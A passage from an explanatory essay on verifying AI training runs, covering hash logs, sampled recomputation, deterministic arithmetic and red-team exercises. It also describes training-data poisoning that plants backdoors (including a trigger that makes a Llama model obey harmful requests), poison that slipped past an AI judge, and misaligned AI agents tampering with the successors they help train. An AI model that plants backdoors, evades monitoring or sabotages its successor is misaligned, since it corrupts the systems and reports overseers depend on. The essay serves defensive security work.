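If this holds, the final checkpoint is exactly what the approved program produces from the recorded data, and nobody has interfered with the run. The state has to include everything the next step depends on. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) includes the weights, the running averages that guide the updates, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. A checkpoint with only the weights can look right and still lead to a different run.

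Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could establish such equations directly, but they are far too slow for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites up to 15 minutes of extra computation to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) produced a single token correctly. For now, a lab has to combine several kinds of evidence that take less computation to produce.

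It can start with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long, that a program computes from a file of any size. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same fingerprint. Before the run, the lab hashes the training data and the code. Signed, reproducible builds then connect the code to the binary, and attestation connects the binary to the machine, as with any verified program. During the run, each step adds a record to a log:

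hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(xᵢ), H(Sᵢ))

H is the hash function. Each record depends on the one before, so changing an old record changes every later one, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice.

The hashes for 100,000 steps take up only 3.2 megabytes, but the states are much larger. If one state takes up ten terabytes, storing all 100,000 would require a million terabytes, and storing every hundredth would require 10,000. Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a serious bottleneck for complete records.

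The hashes alone let the lab detect a swapped checkpoint, because it can compare the checkpoint's hash with the logged one before loading it. The program that keeps the log is a good candidate for verification. It mainly has to guarantee that after any sequence of requests, the log still begins with everything it contained before. The program should run on its own machine, because otherwise an intruder with root access to a training server could delete the log and the evidence in it.

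A proof of this rule guarantees that the records stay the same, but not that they were true when they were made. A hijacked server can carry out a step wrongly and submit the correct hash of the wrong result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes moving the record-keeping closer to the calculation. A dedicated processor would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, so that an auditor could trace the final weights back to their random starting point. Labs can't buy such hardware yet, so they need another way to check the records.

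### Recomputing a sample

A lab can load a recorded state on a different machine, repeat the next few steps and compare the results. This check doesn't rely on the original accelerator or its unverified firmware.

If the lab recomputes a randomly chosen share *p* of the steps and an attacker has altered *k* of them, the chance of checking at least one altered step is about

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the lab recomputed 1% of steps, it would have a 99.3% chance of catching an attacker who altered 500 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one who altered a single step. One step may be enough, because an intruder who briefly controls the server can replace the weights with a poisoned version and record them as that step's result. Every later step is then computed correctly from the poisoned weights. Jin and colleagues divide a run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps.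 If the tampering affects a single block, an auditor who rechecks half the blocks has only a 50% chance of finding it.

Auditors can try to improve these odds by choosing suspicious steps to check. Xia and colleagues direct most checks at steps where the prediction error changed unusually or the weights moved unusually far. They tested a prototype by planting three faults in a 100-step run that adapted a seven-billion-parameter model. Checking ten randomly chosen steps found one of the faults, a false report about the size of an update. Checks aimed directly at the other two found them as well.

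In a further test on a smaller model, the method's performance depended on the fault. When the learning rate was quadrupled at five steps, the auditor needed 12 targeted checks instead of 37 random ones for a 90% chance of hitting an altered step, and the audit took about half the time. When five updates were skipped, the altered steps looked ordinary, and the targeted method needed 46 checks and took 38% longer than random sampling. Xia and colleagues set the numbers of checks knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A careful saboteur would make the altered steps look ordinary, so a lab should keep a large share of its checks random.

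The attacker must not know in advance which steps the lab will check. Jin and colleagues advise waiting until training has finished to check, because checks during the run can reveal a pattern. That suits a customer who has paid someone else to train a model, but a lab that waited until the end of a 90-day run could lose all 90 days. It would do better to close the log every hour and have a small verified program choose steps from that hour at random. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a hardware-protected program rechecks the calculations at secret times during training.

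Sampling also works partly by deterrence. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes it for agreements between rival states and uses this condition for when cheating doesn't pay:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

A lab should rely less on deterrence than a treaty inspector can, and recompute more of the training run, because an anonymous hacker abroad who is caught may lose only the access, while a state caught violating a treaty has a lot to lose.

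### Arithmetic that doesn't repeat

Recomputation relies on honest machines producing the same results, which they often don't. Two training runs from different random starting points end with different, equally valid weights, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, so the lab has to start each check from a recorded state. Even then, rounding and the order of additions can change the results. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same operation produces 0 on an Nvidia L40S processor and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100. Over a whole run, such differences can add up to different weights.

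An auditor can accept small differences, as Jin and colleagues do. The attacks on weights that they tried needed changes that were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. The method was less safe for checking a model's answers in a 16-bit format, where an attack could stay within the tolerance, so they recommend at least 32 bits for that purpose. The method also needs a lot of storage, with records growing by at least 1.4 gigabytes per second of training for a 14-billion-parameter model.

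The alternative is to make the arithmetic repeat exactly. Xia and colleagues forced the accelerators to calculate in a fixed way and reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The repeat runs used the same type of accelerator and the same software. *OPEN-1B* (2026) goes further and presents a small language model whose training anyone can reproduce, step by step, on ordinary processors, Nvidia cards or Apple hardware. The training data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps are public.

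| Method | Results must match | Models measured | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Within a tolerance | 8 and 14 billion parameters | 11% to 36% more time |
| Xia and colleagues | Exactly, on the same type of accelerator | 7 billion parameters | 13% to 50% more time |
| *OPEN-1B* | Exactly, on several makers' hardware | 1 billion parameters | Main calculations several times slower |

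Xia and colleagues found that nearly all the extra time went on the fixed arithmetic, while hashing and saving checkpoints added less than 1%. The slowdown grew with the length of the training texts, from 13% at 512 tokens to 50% at 2,048, but was smaller for the larger of two models. Nobody has published such a measurement for a frontier training run, where thousands of accelerators also have to combine their results in a fixed order. On a $200 million run, a 13% slowdown would cost about $26 million, whereas recomputing 1% of the steps would cost about $2 million.

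Two accelerators of the same type may also agree exactly on a wrong result if every chip of that type has the same flaw or backdoor. Recomputing on another maker's hardware would expose the error. *Hawkeye* may be a cheaper way to do this, since Xia and colleagues report that it reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

Recomputation also catches accidental errors. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests, and that Google looks for the resulting errors with software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. Cankaya warns that a mismatch doesn't reveal whether the cause was malice, a software bug or a stray bit flip. That ambiguity could wreck a treaty, but a lab can return to the last good checkpoint without first finding the cause.

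### Data that were bad from the start

If every hash matches and every recomputed step agrees, the lab knows that the approved program ran on the recorded data. The checks still succeed if someone poisoned the data before the lab hashed them, an attack that Xia and colleagues exclude from what their system can detect. The checks also succeed if the approved code has a badly chosen learning rate. This is a harder form of the earlier problem of wrong specifications, because nobody can state precisely what makes a trillion words of text harmless, whereas engineers can specify how many bytes may leave a gateway.

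Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

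The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when the researchers adapted finished models with smaller sets of examples. They taught a Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely weakened the attack.

These experiments don't show that 250 documents could plant a dangerous backdoor in a frontier model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, the models were small, and the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives safety training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

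Filtering the data offers only limited protection. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to plant 250,000, which they put at 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. The calculation assumes that the 13-billion-parameter result holds for a model hundreds of times larger, and that nobody notices 250,000 documents with the same trigger. But attackers can make poisoned data harder to spot. Banerjee and Aarne describe one technique, Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples got past an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked.

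Attackers can poison public training data without breaking into a lab. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. The data for later training stages are usually private, so an attacker needs inside access to poison them, but Banerjee and Aarne suspect that labs check these data less carefully. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods for the screening in their SL5 draft are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

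Good records still help after a lab discovers poisoned data. If the lab knows where each document came from and which training step used it, it can find every step that the poison affected. Undoing the damage may be expensive, though. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through a run, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the run, so going back to a clean checkpoint means starting almost from the beginning.

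Neither proofs nor filters can certify the data, so Banerjee and Aarne also want labs to examine the finished model's behaviour and internal workings, and to monitor and restrict the model in use in case it is compromised. The worst case they consider is a model with a secret loyalty, which works for the attacker without needing a trigger. They also count misaligned AI agents as possible saboteurs, because an agent that helps to train its successor could tamper with it. Verified software can help by preventing such agents from changing the log or the approved code.

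### Red teams for training

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise test attacks on AI labs' training systems before an enemy attacks them. Their model is Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and the results contributed to the eventual creation of US Cyber Command.

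The proposal divides the work between two kinds of specialist. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into the data stores, computing clusters and development systems. Security firms that specialise in machine learning would start with some access and try to degrade a model or plant a backdoor. The attackers would work on a copy of the training system, since damaging a real run could cost millions. In the first rounds they would have full access and know all the defences. The organisers would then remove these advantages step by step to learn what stops them.

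One or two companies would volunteer at first, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The government would keep the results classified but share anonymized lessons with the participants.

Splitting the teams makes them easier to recruit, but split teams could miss attacks that require both skills. Banerjee and Aarne also don't know how to test the poisoning of early training data, because the effect has to survive everything the lab does to the model afterwards. The exercises would suit recomputation checks much better. A red team could alter a known number of steps in a copied run, and the lab could count how many the checks caught. No independent red team has tested any of the recomputation systems described here.

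### Power, cooling and management controllers

Attackers can use the checks themselves to disrupt training. The system in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* ends training when it finds too large a discrepancy, so anyone who can cause one that large can stop the run. A lab would do better to discard the affected steps and continue from a good checkpoint, but even that delays training, which may be the attacker's only goal.

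The most direct way to delay a lab is to attack the building. Guo and Tomlinson note that attacks on the systems that control power and cooling can shut down a data centre, but they leave the defence of those systems to a separate project. Neither a proof that the training program is correct nor a verified kernel like seL4 helps when the machines have no electricity. seL4's availability theorem shows only that one program can't take another's resources.

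Repeated short interruptions could do more harm than one long one, because they are easier to mistake for ordinary faults. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every half hour and takes another half hour to restart. An interruption at a random moment would waste 45 minutes on average, so eight a day would waste six hours, or a quarter of the lab's computing time. If the attacker always struck just before a checkpoint, the lab would lose a third of its computing time.

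Guo and Tomlinson describe a way to reduce such losses. When one machine fails, the others can recompute only that machine's part of the step, without going back to a checkpoint. This works well against scattered failures but not against a power cut that stops the whole cluster.

An attacker could also sabotage training through the servers' management controllers, which administrators use for tasks such as switching machines on and off and reading their temperatures. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses that include leaked credentials, insecure remote access and memory errors. Proofs could help here because the controllers run software. Manufacturers could prove that this software has no memory errors, and a lab could route commands to the controllers through a verified program that refuses to switch off more than a few machines an hour without two people's approval. The program would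 need an exception for fires and cooling failures, which an attacker who controlled the temperature sensors could trigger. The lab still needs guards, backup generators and a second site to protect against someone cutting the power cable.
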